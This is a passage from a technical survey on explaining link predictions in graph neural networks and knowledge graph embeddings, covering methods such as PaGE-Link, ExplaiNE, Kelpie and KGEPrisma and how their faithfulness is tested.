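The explainer then minimises $-\log F_{uv}(m)$ plus its usual penalties. Each edge has a single mask value, even if its messages reach both endpoints.

The same wrapping works for explainers that select nodes and features. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2023), introduced for node classification, builds an explanation greedily so that the prediction stays the same when random noise replaces everything else. *Explaining Link Prediction in Graph Neural Networks*, Fu's 2024 master's thesis at TU Delft, extends it to links. The search starts from the most similar nodes and takes shortcuts to run faster. Its masks are binary, so it avoids fractional edges. Fu also defines an edge-level version of Zorro's fidelity measure for explainers that return edge masks, and reports better performance and efficiency on Cora and PubMed.

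None of these masks can show evidence against a link, because edges that weaken the prediction get values near zero, just as irrelevant edges do. A pharmacologist deciding whether to test a predicted drug interaction would want to know which recorded interactions count against it.

Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, tested how much this matters. They explained the cosine similarity between node embeddings, which many link predictors use as their score. They split each explanation's edges at a threshold of 0.5 for GNNExplainer and 0 for two gradient methods, then recomputed the similarity using only the edges above the threshold, and again using only those below it. If an explanation separates evidence for similarity from evidence against it, the similarity should rise when only the edges above the threshold are kept and fall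 when only those below it are kept.

Their measure of success, effect overlap, compares how often the similarity rises in the two cases. If it rises for a share $p$ of node pairs in one case and $q$ in the other, and falls for the rest, the overlap is

$$\frac{1-|p-q|}{1+|p-q|}$$

which is 0 for perfect separation and 1 for none. On Cora, with embeddings trained to reconstruct the graph, GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.451 and that of integrated gradients was 0.013. By this formula, $p$ and $q$ differed by about 38 percentage points for GNNExplainer and 97 for integrated gradients. The effects of integrated gradients also changed little when Daza and colleagues dropped up to 90% of the selected edges.

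Signed scores didn't always work. With one training method on a network of actors, keeping only the edges that integrated gradients marked as positive lowered the similarity by 0.087 on average. The test also measures how well GNNExplainer sorts edges by sign, although it was designed to preserve a prediction instead. And the paper's formulas multiply each kept edge by its explanation value, so edges with negative gradients get negative weights, which the model wasn't trained on. The results are a good reason to use a signed method when evidence against a link matters, but they don't establish that gradients find the right edges.

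In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) use Shapley values, which also have signs, to explain predicted links in terms of past events. They replace each removed event with an average one, then split its Shapley value among its features, its timing and its role in passing on information from more distant nodes. They report that their method matches or outperforms earlier temporal explainers on three benchmarks. With the finer split, they also found that a common implementation of TGAT, a GNN for changing networks, read timestamps incorrectly, so such explanations can help find bugs even if they would not satisfy an end user.

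### Why PaGE-Link returns paths

An edge mask may select scattered edges that touch neither endpoint of the predicted link. PaGE-Link instead explains the link by paths between its endpoints. PaGE-Link's inventors argue that someone who asks why two nodes are linked wants to see how they are connected. There are also far fewer paths than subgraphs. In a random graph with $n$ nodes and fixed density, the logarithm of the number of subgraphs grows like $n^2$, while the logarithm of the expected number of paths grows at most like $n\log n$.

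PaGE-Link is meant for graphs with several types of nodes and edges. Such graphs often represent features as nodes, so a path between two nodes can pass through a feature they share. For example, vanilla ice cream and vanilla cookies might both be joined to a node called "vanilla". Both might also be joined to "grocery", but a path through that node would explain little because so many products are joined to it. PaGE-Link therefore looks for short paths that avoid nodes with many neighbours.

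It first prunes the computation graph to its k-core by repeatedly removing nodes, other than the endpoints, that have fewer than $k$ neighbours. With $k=2$, this removes only dead ends, which can't lie on a path between the endpoints. Higher values can also remove useful nodes. In a large random graph with an average of seven neighbours per node, pruning with $k=5$ keeps about 69% of the nodes and edges.

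PaGE-Link then learns a mask using two losses. The prediction loss is the same as GNNExplainer's and favours edges that preserve the predicted link. The path loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{path} = -\alpha\sum_{e\ \text{on a path}} M_e + \beta\sum_{e\ \text{off the paths}} M_e$$

where $\sigma(M_e)$ is the mask value of edge $e$. This raises the mask values of edges on the best current paths and lowers the rest. To find those paths, the method gives each path $p$ the score

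$$\sum_{(u,v)\in p}\bigl(\log\sigma(M_{uv})-\log D_v\bigr)$$

where $D_v$ is the number of neighbours of the node that the edge leads to. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, returns the top five. The method updates the mask, searches again and repeats. The best paths under the final mask become the explanation.

The degree penalty is strong. Suppose "grocery" has 1,000 neighbours and "vanilla" has 10. If the two paths are otherwise alike, the one through "grocery" wins only if the product of its mask values is more than 100 times the other's. Since mask values can't exceed 1, the path through "vanilla" always wins if its product is above 0.01.

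### How PaGE-Link performed

The method's inventors tested it on two graphs to which they had added links with known reasons. The first was a citation network, where they added "likes" edges between authors and papers already joined by a path of at most three edges that avoided high-degree nodes. The correct explanation for each added edge was up to five such paths, chosen for their low-degree nodes. The second was an artificial graph of a shop's users, items and attributes. Users buy items with attributes they have a hidden preference for, or items that similar users bought, and the inventors added "likes" edges by the same path rule. The link predictor was an RGCN, a GNN for graphs with several edge types, with a dot-product decoder.

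The table compares PaGE-Link with versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer adapted to links. AUC is the chance that an edge on a correct path gets a higher mask value than an edge that isn't on one. The hit rate is how often an explainer's top 50 edges include a complete correct path.

| Test | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation graph, AUC | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
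| Shop graph, AUC | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |
| Citation graph, hit rate | 0.2% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Shop graph, hit rate | 0.8% | 3.2% | 70.5% |

The test favours PaGE-Link because the correct explanations were built to be short paths through low-degree nodes, the kind it is designed to find. The results show that it can recover such paths when they are the reason for a link, but a real user doesn't know whether they are the reason.

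In the human study described earlier, respondents saw the three explanations side by side without the methods' names, and most answers favoured PaGE-Link. In one example from the citation graph, the model recommends a paper to Vipin Kumar, and the explanation is a path through Shashi Shekhar, who wrote that paper and had coauthored another with Kumar. People find this kind of explanation easy to understand, but the model's prediction may have depended on something else.

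### Did the model use the path?

An encoder with a dot-product decoder computes an embedding for each endpoint and compares the two, without tracing a path between them. In the toy graph, node b has no neighbours, so no path connects it to a, yet the model gives a–b a probability of 0.73 because their features are similar. PaGE-Link would have no path to return as an explanation. The PaGE-Link paper argues that models rarely predict links between disconnected nodes in practice, and it doesn't try to explain why a model did not predict a link.

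Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, work out what the encoder and decoder do in LightGCN, a popular recommender with no non-linear functions. A user's final embedding is a weighted sum of the starting embeddings of nodes in the user's neighbourhood. On the user's side, node $w$ therefore contributes

$$c_{u,w}\; e_w\cdot z_i$$

to the score of item $i$. Here $e_w$ is the starting embedding of $w$, $c_{u,w}$ is its weight in the user's embedding, and $z_i$ is the item's final embedding. The formula doesn't ask whether a path connects $w$ to the item.

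These explanations keep the largest contributions, positive or negative, on each side of the edge and connect each selected node to its own endpoint. They also include the amount of the score left unexplained, so readers can tell when an explanation is incomplete. In one example, the 15 nodes selected per side account for 1.33 of a score of 1.91, or 69%. The exact calculation only works for linear models.

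Paths can account for the entire score when the encoder is linear, the score is a dot product, and all nodes have orthogonal features. Only nodes in both neighbourhoods then contribute, and each of these nodes connects the two endpoints. Paths miss more of the score when unconnected nodes have similar features.

Whether the degree penalty matches the model depends on the encoder. Suppose the features are orthogonal unit vectors. In a one-layer graph convolutional network without trained weights or a non-linear function, a common neighbour $w$ contributes $1/(\tilde d_w\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v})$, so the model also discounts nodes with many neighbours. The toy model takes a plain mean, so $w$ contributes $1/(d_u d_v)$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the endpoints' neighbour counts. That model relies on "grocery" as much as "vanilla", and PaGE-Link would hide this from the user. *PAGSL* (2026),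 which recommends scholars to one another, similarly removes general fields such as "Statistics" so that its paths go through more specific ones such as "Internet of Things".

Symmetry causes another mismatch. In a ring of eight nodes with identical features, a standard GNN gives every node the same embedding, so it gives a pair of nodes two steps apart the same score as a pair four steps apart. A path explainer limited to three edges would explain the link between the first pair and return nothing for the second. In *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026) report that the share of edges a standard GNN can't tell apart by structure is typically between 0 and 0.4 in real graphs. Different node features can break these ties, and so can marking the two endpoints before the GNN runs, which is the labeling trick described in *Understanding Generalization in Node and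 Link Prediction* (2025).

### Testing paths against other subgraphs

PaGE-Link's prediction loss arguably ties its paths to the model, since it gives edges high mask values for preserving the prediction. But the path loss also raises the mask values of edges just for being on a path. Deleting those edges would test whether the model's prediction depends on them.

*Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) ran this deletion test on models that predict missing facts. On the knowledge graph FB15k-237, deleting PaGE-Link's top path lowered the predicted fact's rank in 6.6% of cases for one model and 58.8% for another. Deleting the top five paths raised these figures to 23.6% and 83.2%, so some of the low rates come from redundancy among paths. Deleting the top path taken from GNNExplainer's mask lowered the rank almost as often as deleting PaGE-Link's,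 in 6.4% and 55.8% of cases. PaGE-Link's path loss therefore made little difference to whether the prediction depended on the chosen path.

Chang and colleagues suspect that PaGE-Link starts reinforcing paths too early, while the mask is still poor. Their method, Power-Link, strengthens all paths up to a chosen length instead of only the current best ones. Its rates for a single path were only slightly higher, at 7.4% and 62.9%. It took 2.4 seconds per prediction, and PaGE-Link took 8 seconds.

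In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) compared paths with other subgraphs as explanations on four knowledge graphs. Their method combines a learned mask with random walks that start from the known entity and the model's top predictions for the missing one. It favours edges among the nodes the walks visit most, which encourages a connected explanation without limiting it to paths. The model they explained, NBFNet, is designed to make predictions from paths, so path explanations should suit it.

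They gave the model only the explanation and measured how highly it ranked the true answer. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. With a budget of 100 edges, the results were:

| Explainer | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.462 | 0.047 | 0.394 | 0.345 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.306 | 0.341 |
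| PGExplainer | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.329 |
| PaGE-Link | 0.442 | 0.151 | 0.298 | 0.308 |
| Power-Link | 0.445 | 0.157 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| RAW-Explainer | 0.499 | 0.234 | 0.392 | 0.459 |

Both path methods did worse than PGExplainer on all four graphs, although Kubo and colleagues could train the path methods on only a fifth of YAGO3-10 because of memory limits. But when explanations were limited to 25 edges, which a person could read more easily, PaGE-Link beat PGExplainer on NELL-995 and YAGO3-10. Disconnected explanations were also less of a problem than one would expect from the argument for paths. PGExplainer's 25-edge explanations on WN18RR averaged 1.49 separate pieces, although one 50-edge example had 13.

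The random walk scored higher than PaGE-Link on three graphs without using the model. This is possible because the test gives credit for edges that lead to the true answer, whether or not the model originally relied on them. On WN18RR, a random walk that also started from the model's top predictions scored 0.498 and RAW-Explainer scored 0.499, so the learned mask added very little there.

Kubo and colleagues also measured how much the true answer's reciprocal rank changed on WN18RR. With a budget of 50 edges, keeping only PaGE-Link's explanation changed it by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.136 for PGExplainer and 0.150 for the plain random walk. Removing the explanation changed it by 0.444 for PaGE-Link, 0.507 for PGExplainer and 0.508 for the random walk. PaGE-Link's paths were therefore about as good as the other subgraphs at preserving the model's behaviour, but removing them had less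 effect than removing the random walk's edges. Part of this gap may come from a three-second limit on PaGE-Link's path search, which could leave it with fewer edges than the budget allowed.

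## How is a predicted edge traced back to the edges an embedding was trained on?

Deleting an edge can change a GNN's score the next time the model runs, but it changes nothing in a shallow embedding such as DeepWalk until the stored vectors are retrained. Tracing an embedding's prediction back to a training edge therefore means working out how the vectors would have differed if they had been trained without that edge.

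*ExplaiNE* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2019) calculates how fast a predicted edge's score would change if a training edge became slightly weaker. Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie argue against deleting the training edge, refitting the embedding and comparing the scores, because a full refit for every candidate edge is too slow even for a moderate number of candidates. They also note that training objectives can have many local optima, so deleting a single edge may produce entirely different vectors, even when training starts from the old ones. The score would then change for reasons that have little to do with the deleted edge.

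### The derivative of a score with respect to a training edge

Let $J(A,Z)$ be the training objective, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $Z$ holds the vectors of all $n$ nodes. Training looks for the vectors $Z^*$ that maximise $J$. At a maximum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_Z J(A,Z^*) = 0$$

Now change the weight $a_e$ of one edge a little. The best vectors shift, but the gradient at the new best vectors must still be zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $a_e$ gives

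$$H\,\frac{\partial Z^*}{\partial a_e} + \frac{\partial\,\nabla_Z J}{\partial a_e} = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to the vectors. The implicit function theorem guarantees that $Z^*$ moves smoothly with $a_e$ as long as $H$ is invertible. Solving for the shift and applying the chain rule to the link score $s(u,v)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial s(u,v)}{\partial a_e} = -\,(\nabla_Z s)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial\,\nabla_Z J}{\partial a_e}$$

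Reading from right to left, the edge pulls on the vectors, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement, and the first factor converts the movement into a change in score. A large positive value means that weakening the edge would lower the score. (If moving all the vectors together leaves $J$ unchanged, $H$ has no inverse, and Kang and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse.)

In one dimension, suppose a node at position $z$ has three neighbours fixed at 1, 0 and 0.5, each with edge weight 1, and the objective is $-\tfrac12\sum_w a_w(z-z_w)^2$. The best position is the neighbours' mean, 0.5. The Hessian is minus the sum of the weights, −3, and the neighbour at 1 contributes $1-0.5=0.5$ to the gradient. Increasing the weight of its edge therefore moves the node toward it at a rate of $0.5/3\approx 0.17$ per unit of weight.

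### From a system of size nd to one of size d

The Hessian has one row for every coordinate of every node, so the linear system has $nd$ unknowns, and solving it takes time proportional to $(nd)^3$. Kang and colleagues make it smaller with three restrictions. They consider only recorded edges that touch $u$, one of the two nodes in the predicted link. They assume the score depends only on the vectors of $u$ and $v$, as it does in nearly all such models. And they hold every vector except $z_u$ fixed, on the grounds that weakening the edge $u$–$w$ affects $z_v$ only indirectly. This leaves

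$$\frac{\partial s(u,v)}{\partial a_{uw}} \approx -\,(\nabla_{z_u} s)^\top H_u^{-1}\,\frac{\partial\,\nabla_{z_u} J}{\partial a_{uw}}$$

where $H_u$ is only $d$ by $d$.

These restrictions were checked on a network of 796 *Game of Thrones* characters with two-dimensional vectors. For 100 random characters, the exact derivative averaged 0.005 for edges that touched $u$ and about −0.0000002 for edges that didn't. The exact and approximate versions gave the same top explanation for all 796 characters and the same top five for 789 of them. They agree partly because the lists are short, as 668 characters have ten or fewer neighbours.

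The approximation makes a large difference to the running time for one predicted link:

| Network | Dimensions | Unknowns in the full system | Exact, seconds | Approximate, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 2 | 68 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| *Game of Thrones* | 2 | 1,592 | 64 | 0.0004 |
| *Game of Thrones* | 8 | 6,368 | 1,490 | 0.001 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 16 | 42,000 | about 1.6 million | 0.007 |
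| DBLP (co-authors) | 32 | 747,488 | out of memory | 0.02 |

The MovieLens figure for the exact version is an estimate, and amounts to about 19 days.

### Which neighbours pull a node towards its predicted partner

Kang and colleagues work out the formula in full for Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), which places linked nodes close together. Its link probability can be written as

$$P_{uv} = \sigma\!\left(c_{uv} - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert z_u - z_v\rVert^2\right)$$

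where $c_{uv}$ depends on how many neighbours the two nodes have, and $\gamma$ is a constant, 0.75 in their experiments. During training, each recorded neighbour pulls $u$ closer and each unlinked node pushes it away. The derivative then has a closed form:

$$\frac{\partial P_{uv}}{\partial a_{uw}} = \gamma^2 P_{uv}(1-P_{uv})\,(z_v - z_u)^\top(-H_u)^{-1}(z_w - z_u)$$

Without the inverse Hessian, this would be the dot product of two vectors, one from $u$ to its predicted partner $v$ and one from $u$ to its neighbour $w$. A neighbour in the same direction as $v$ supports the link, and one in the opposite direction counts against it. The dot product also scales with the distance from $u$ to $w$, so the best explanation is the neighbour that lies farthest in the direction of $v$.

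The Hessian discounts directions that contain many nodes the model is unsure whether to link to $u$. Suppose $u$ is at (0, 0), $v$ is at (1, 1), and $u$ has neighbours at (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with $v$ are 2 and 1, so the neighbour at (2, 0) ranks first. If $-H_u$ is four times as large in the horizontal direction as in the vertical one, the values become 0.5 and 1, and the order reverses. The factor $P_{uv}(1-P_{uv})$ is the same for every neighbour, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But it makes all the values small when the model is very sure of a link, so values for different links aren't comparable.

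In the karate-club network, a real graph with 34 members and 78 friendships, CNE predicts a link between members 33 and 24. ExplaiNE gives positive values to friends of member 33 who pull 33's vector towards 24's, and negative values to friends who pull it away. It can therefore identify evidence against a link, as integrated gradients can but GNNExplainer's mask cannot.

### Do the explanations make sense?

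Nobody has a list of correct explanations for these networks, so Kang and colleagues compared ExplaiNE's output with information the embedding never used, such as film genres. In the MovieLens data, 943 users rated 1,682 films. For one user, the model recommended *Batman*, and the five rated films that ExplaiNE ranked highest were all action films, including *Batman Forever*. Across users, the top five explanations overlapped in genre with the recommended film more than films chosen at random from the user's ratings did.

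Individual explanations can still look odd. The top explanation for the action thriller *The Replacement Killers* was *Spice World*, a musical comedy. The model saw only who rated what, so this explanation may accurately reflect a pattern in the ratings. Genre overlap can't show whether it does, because it measures whether an explanation is plausible to a person.

The DBLP evaluation assumed that when two researchers wrote one paper together, a third author of that paper may have introduced them. ExplaiNE recovered these third authors much better than a random ranking. Counting common neighbours, which was not tested as a baseline, would probably also recover many of them, because all the authors of a paper are linked to one another.

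The derivation requires an objective that varies smoothly with the edge weights. In DeepWalk and node2vec, the edge weights determine the probability that a random walk follows each edge, and the objective approaches a known function of those probabilities as the number of walks grows. Kang and colleagues therefore expect ExplaiNE to extend to both. They also derive the formulas for LINE, another shallow embedding, but all their experiments use CNE.

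### Weakening an edge is not deleting it

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in the weight, while a deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. In the one-dimensional example, the derivative for the neighbour at position 1 is 0.17, but deleting that neighbour lowers the mean by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25. For a mean over $k$ neighbours, the derivative is always $(k-1)/k$ times the size of the change from deletion, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order, and the gap between them is small in large neighbourhoods.

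Other gaps don't shrink in this way. If a deletion would send the training to a different optimum, the derivative can't reflect that jump. ExplaiNE avoids such jumps because they make scores erratic, but a pharmacologist who asks what the model would have predicted without a certain record is asking about the result of an actual refit, including any jump. Like other gradients, these derivatives can also miss redundant edges. The experiments compare the approximate derivative with the exact one, but they don't compare either with the result of deleting an edge and refitting.

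### Estimating the effect of removing a fact

A knowledge graph gives every edge a direction and a type. Each edge is a fact with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Most link predictors for such graphs store a vector for every entity and every relation. DistMult, for example, scores a fact with

$$s(h,r,t) = \sum_k z_{h,k}\,r_k\,z_{t,k}$$

which is a dot product with one weight per latent dimension, set by the relation. TransE instead checks whether the head's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the tail's vector. Either way, an explainer that scored the inputs would only identify which components of the vectors mattered most, which Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, consider uninformative for people. Explainers for these models therefore usually look for influential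 training facts.

Two methods from 2019 began as attacks, designed to find the one fact whose removal or addition would most damage a prediction. CRIAGE approximates the change in score after a removal with a first-order Taylor expansion, so, like ExplaiNE, it relies on small changes. As Rossi and colleagues point out, it only considers facts whose tail is one of the two entities in the prediction. It therefore can't use (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) to explain Obama's nationality, because the tail of that fact is Honolulu. It is also unclear how to adapt CRIAGE to models such as TransE that don't multiply vectors.

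Data Poisoning moves the head's vector a small step in the direction that lowers the predicted score fastest. It then looks for the training facts about that head whose scores fall the most. With DistMult we can work out what this selects. The gradient of the predicted score with respect to $z_h$ has the components $r_k z_{t,k}$, so a step of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score of another fact $(h,r',t')$ by

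$$\epsilon\sum_k (r_k z_{t,k})(r'_k z_{t',k})$$

Data Poisoning therefore favours facts that move the head's vector in the same direction as the prediction does. This is geometrically similar to ExplaiNE applied to CNE, but Data Poisoning omits the Hessian, so it ignores how strongly the other facts constrain the vector.

### Kelpie retrains a single vector

Both attack methods score facts one at a time, which Rossi and colleagues argue is often not enough. For example, removing (Barack Obama, president of, USA) probably won't change his predicted nationality, because another fact places him in the 109th US Congress. Their method, Kelpie, searches for small groups of facts and defines two kinds of explanation.

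A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts about the head entity that changes the model's top answer if we remove them and retrain. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about the head entity that would lead the model to give the same answer for other entities if we added those facts to them. For example, if adding (Xi Jinping, president of, USA) made the model predict that Xi is American, then Obama's having been president of the USA would be a sufficient explanation for the prediction that he is American.

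Kelpie's necessary explanations are counterfactuals with a retraining step. Its sufficient explanations differ from the factual explanations of GNN explainers. An embedding trained on only two or three facts would be meaningless, so Kelpie transfers the facts to other entities rather than training on them alone.

For a tail prediction, Kelpie proceeds in three steps:

1. It keeps the 20 facts about the head whose other entity is closest to the predicted tail in the graph. For Obama's nationality, the presidency has distance 0, his birth in Honolulu has distance 1, and Bill Gates's support for him has distance 2.
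2. It tests a set of facts by adding a copy of the head to the trained model. The copy gets all of the head's facts except the ones under test, and Kelpie trains only the copy's vector, leaving all others frozen. It does the same for a second copy that has all the facts, and compares how highly the two copies rank the predicted tail.
3. It tries single facts first, then groups of up to four, starting with groups whose members scored well individually. It stops when a group has a large enough effect, or returns the best group it found.

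The second copy is a control. Training involves random choices, so a retrained vector differs a little from the original even when no fact is missing. Comparing the two copies cancels much of this difference.

Kelpie and ExplaiNE both hold the rest of the embedding fixed while one vector adjusts. ExplaiNE calculates the adjustment from a derivative, while Kelpie finds it by training, so Kelpie can measure the effects of full deletions and of groups of facts. This takes many more computations. Twenty facts form 6,195 groups of one to four, so the search needs to stop early. Kondylakis reran Kelpie's experiments in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper* and found that they support the Kelpie paper's main findings.

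Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) list Kelpie's first step, the filtering of candidate facts, among its known problems. The filter uses distance in the graph, not the model, so it can discard a distant fact that the model relies on before Kelpie tests it. *Hakken* (2026) saves time differently, by training a surrogate once and using it to estimate how the original model would respond to added or removed facts. This takes seconds for thousands of candidates, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the surrogate approximates the original model.

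### KGEPrisma looks for patterns among similar facts

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presents KGEPrisma, a method that generates explanations without retraining or removal. It is based on the assumption that entities with similar vectors have similar surroundings in the graph. KGEPrisma joins the vectors of a predicted fact into one and finds the 40 training facts with the closest joined vectors. It keeps the pairs of entities that have the predicted relation, and creates false pairs by swapping one entity for a random one. It then lists the short chains of relations around each pair, replacing each entity's name with its type. A simple model learns which chains distinguish the true pairs from the false ones, and KGEPrisma fills the best chains with actual facts about the predicted pair.

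In one case, DistMult predicted that an actor's net worth is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma's explanation was that the actor had appeared in films with budgets in US dollars. The AnyBURL Explainer, which learns logical rules from the graph without using the embedding, explained the prediction by an award nomination the actor shared with another actor.

To test the explanations, Wehner and colleagues took 30 facts that a model ranked first, removed all the facts in their explanations from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the 30 facts after retraining, averaged over ten runs. It was 1 before the removal, and lower values mean that the removed facts mattered more.

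| Facts removed | TransE, FB15k-237 | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Random path nearby | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Data Poisoning | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Kelpie | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| KGEPrisma (HSIC-Lasso version) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

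In the first row, where nothing was removed, retraining alone lowered DistMult's score from 1 to 0.84 on FB15k-237 and to 0.64 on the small Kinship graph. For any method that relies on retraining, a single run therefore can't show that removing a fact caused a change.

KGEPrisma's clear lead on DistMult may come partly from removing more facts. Kelpie removes at most four per prediction, while KGEPrisma's explanations can include every set of facts that fits a chain, and the tables don't show how many each method removed. On Kinship, where TransE relies on facts that are inverses of each other, Kelpie and Data Poisoning found those inverses more reliably than KGEPrisma did. No method explained TransE's predictions on FB15k-237. Most of the facts TransE ranked first there link an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City, and Wehner and colleagues conclude that the model memorised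 them.

KGEPrisma also runs at about 50 to 200 times Kelpie's speed on Kinship, but it may lose information by replacing entity names with types. Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, built rules that imitate a link predictor and compared general rules with rules that name particular entities, such as "people with US nationality speak English". The rules were scored on how well they separate facts the model accepts from facts it rejects, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the ComplEx model on FB15k-237, naming entities raised the score from 0.71 to 0.93. Learning the rules only from facts with similar vectors, as KGEPrisma does, did not raise it further.

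### Short explanations or effective ones

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, address the missing fact counts directly. They define an explanation as a set of facts $X$ that solves two problems at once:

$$\text{minimise } |X| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{maximise } \Psi(X)$$

For a necessary explanation $X$, $\Psi(X)$ is how many places the prediction drops after removing $X$ and fully retraining the model. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and better on at least one of the two. If removing one fact lowers a prediction by 15 places and removing two facts lowers it by 30, neither explanation is better than the other.

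The definition doesn't specify how an algorithm searches for explanations. ExplaiNE considers only edges that touch $u$, CRIAGE restricts the tails, and Kelpie stops at four facts, all to save time. A wider search might find a shorter explanation with the same effect. Lonardi and colleagues also allow explanations made of facts that are missing from the graph but plausible under a generative model. If the graph doesn't record that France borders Germany, adding this fact could raise the score of (France, located in, Europe).

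One experiment compared four explanation algorithms on FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 310,116 facts. It used ComplEx, a relative of DistMult that uses complex numbers to represent the direction of a relation, and 50 test facts chosen at random from those the trained model ranked first. For each algorithm, all 50 explanations were removed from the training data at once and the model was retrained.

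| Algorithm | Mean number of facts | Mean drop in rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

Only Kelpie and Data Poisoning are unbeaten on mean drop in rank. Kelpie's explanations have about twice the effect of Data Poisoning's but are about four times as long. When each explanation is limited to one fact, the two methods are practically tied, and which one is ahead depends on the measure. Kelpie does slightly better on mean reciprocal rank.

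The averages also don't show how few predictions changed. CRIAGE's figures are possible only if 48 of the 50 predictions stayed first, one fell to second and one to seventh. AnyBURL has almost the same average drop but moved seven predictions. Lonardi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures together with the length of the explanations.

Most predictions stayed first whichever algorithm chose the facts to remove. Kelpie defines a necessary explanation as one that changes the top answer, yet 36 of the 50 predictions it explained stayed first after nearly four facts per prediction were removed. When no group of facts passes its threshold, Kelpie returns the best group it found, which may explain some of these cases. Others may occur because Kelpie's shortcut freezes vectors that a full retraining adjusts, and once those vectors adjust, the remaining facts can make up for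 the missing ones. Fifty predictions from one model on one graph are too few to establish a general ranking of the algorithms, and Lonardi and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration.

### The algorithms ignore what the facts mean

Lonardi and colleagues also warn that all these algorithms measure how strongly a fact sways a score without taking into account what the fact means. A necessary explanation can show a chemist whether the model would rank "A produces B" lower if nobody had recorded that A reacts with C, but not whether that reaction has anything to do with producing B.

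An explanation that makes no sense may still be correct. Rossi and colleagues imagine a model that predicts Obama's nationality from the fact that he is left-handed. Citing that fact would be a useful explanation, even though it is a poor reason for the prediction, because it would reveal that the model relies on a spurious correlation. An algorithm that favoured sensible facts might hide this reliance.

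*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) still selects a few facts to remove, but presents each with paths to try to show what it means for the prediction. These paths connect the head to the tail and follow rules that hold often in the graph. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a material's synthesis used dichloromethane as its solvent, and the path runs through a second material that appears in the same paper and also uses that solvent. Materials scientists preferred such paths to isolated facts. Sun and colleagues report that adding eXpath improved explanations by about 20% on two removal-based measures, although single facts sometimes scored higher in sparse graphs. Because the paths come from the graph and the removal test applies only to the facts, a convincing path doesn't show that the embedding encodes the rule behind it.

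## How can one tell whether an explanation of an edge is correct?

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect the reason to be, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. For example, if a model predicted Obama's nationality from his left-handedness, an explanation citing that trait would be faithful but implausible. Human studies, such as the one that favoured PaGE-Link's paths, measure plausibility, but measuring faithfulness requires tests that involve the model.

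### Known reasons, removals and curves

When researchers build a graph by a known rule, they can compare an explanation with that rule. Sensitivity is the share of truly important edges that the explainer marks as important, and specificity is the share of unimportant edges that it leaves unmarked. This comparison measures faithfulness only if the model learned the rule. (Known communities can serve in a similar way as a check on latent dimensions.)

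Fidelity needs no known reason. Let $p(G)$ be the model's probability for the predicted edge on the full graph and $S$ the explanation. The usual definitions, which Yuan and colleagues give for graph classifiers, become

$$\text{Fid}^+ = p(G)-p(G\setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = p(G)-p(S)$$

Fid+ removes the explanation and should be high. Fid− keeps only the explanation and should be low. Both are averages over many predictions. In the five-node toy graph, where a–b has a probability of 0.731, deleting edges gives:

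| Explanation of a–b | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| a–x | 0.052 | −0.087 |
| a–z | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The edge a–x is the better explanation by Fid+. The result for Fid− depends on whether the formula uses a signed or an absolute difference. Keeping only a–x makes the model more confident than it was, so a–x scores better on the signed version above. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the absolute difference, which gives a–z a perfect score and a–x a worse one. Fidelity also depends on how the evaluator removes an edge, as Di Mauro and colleagues showed.

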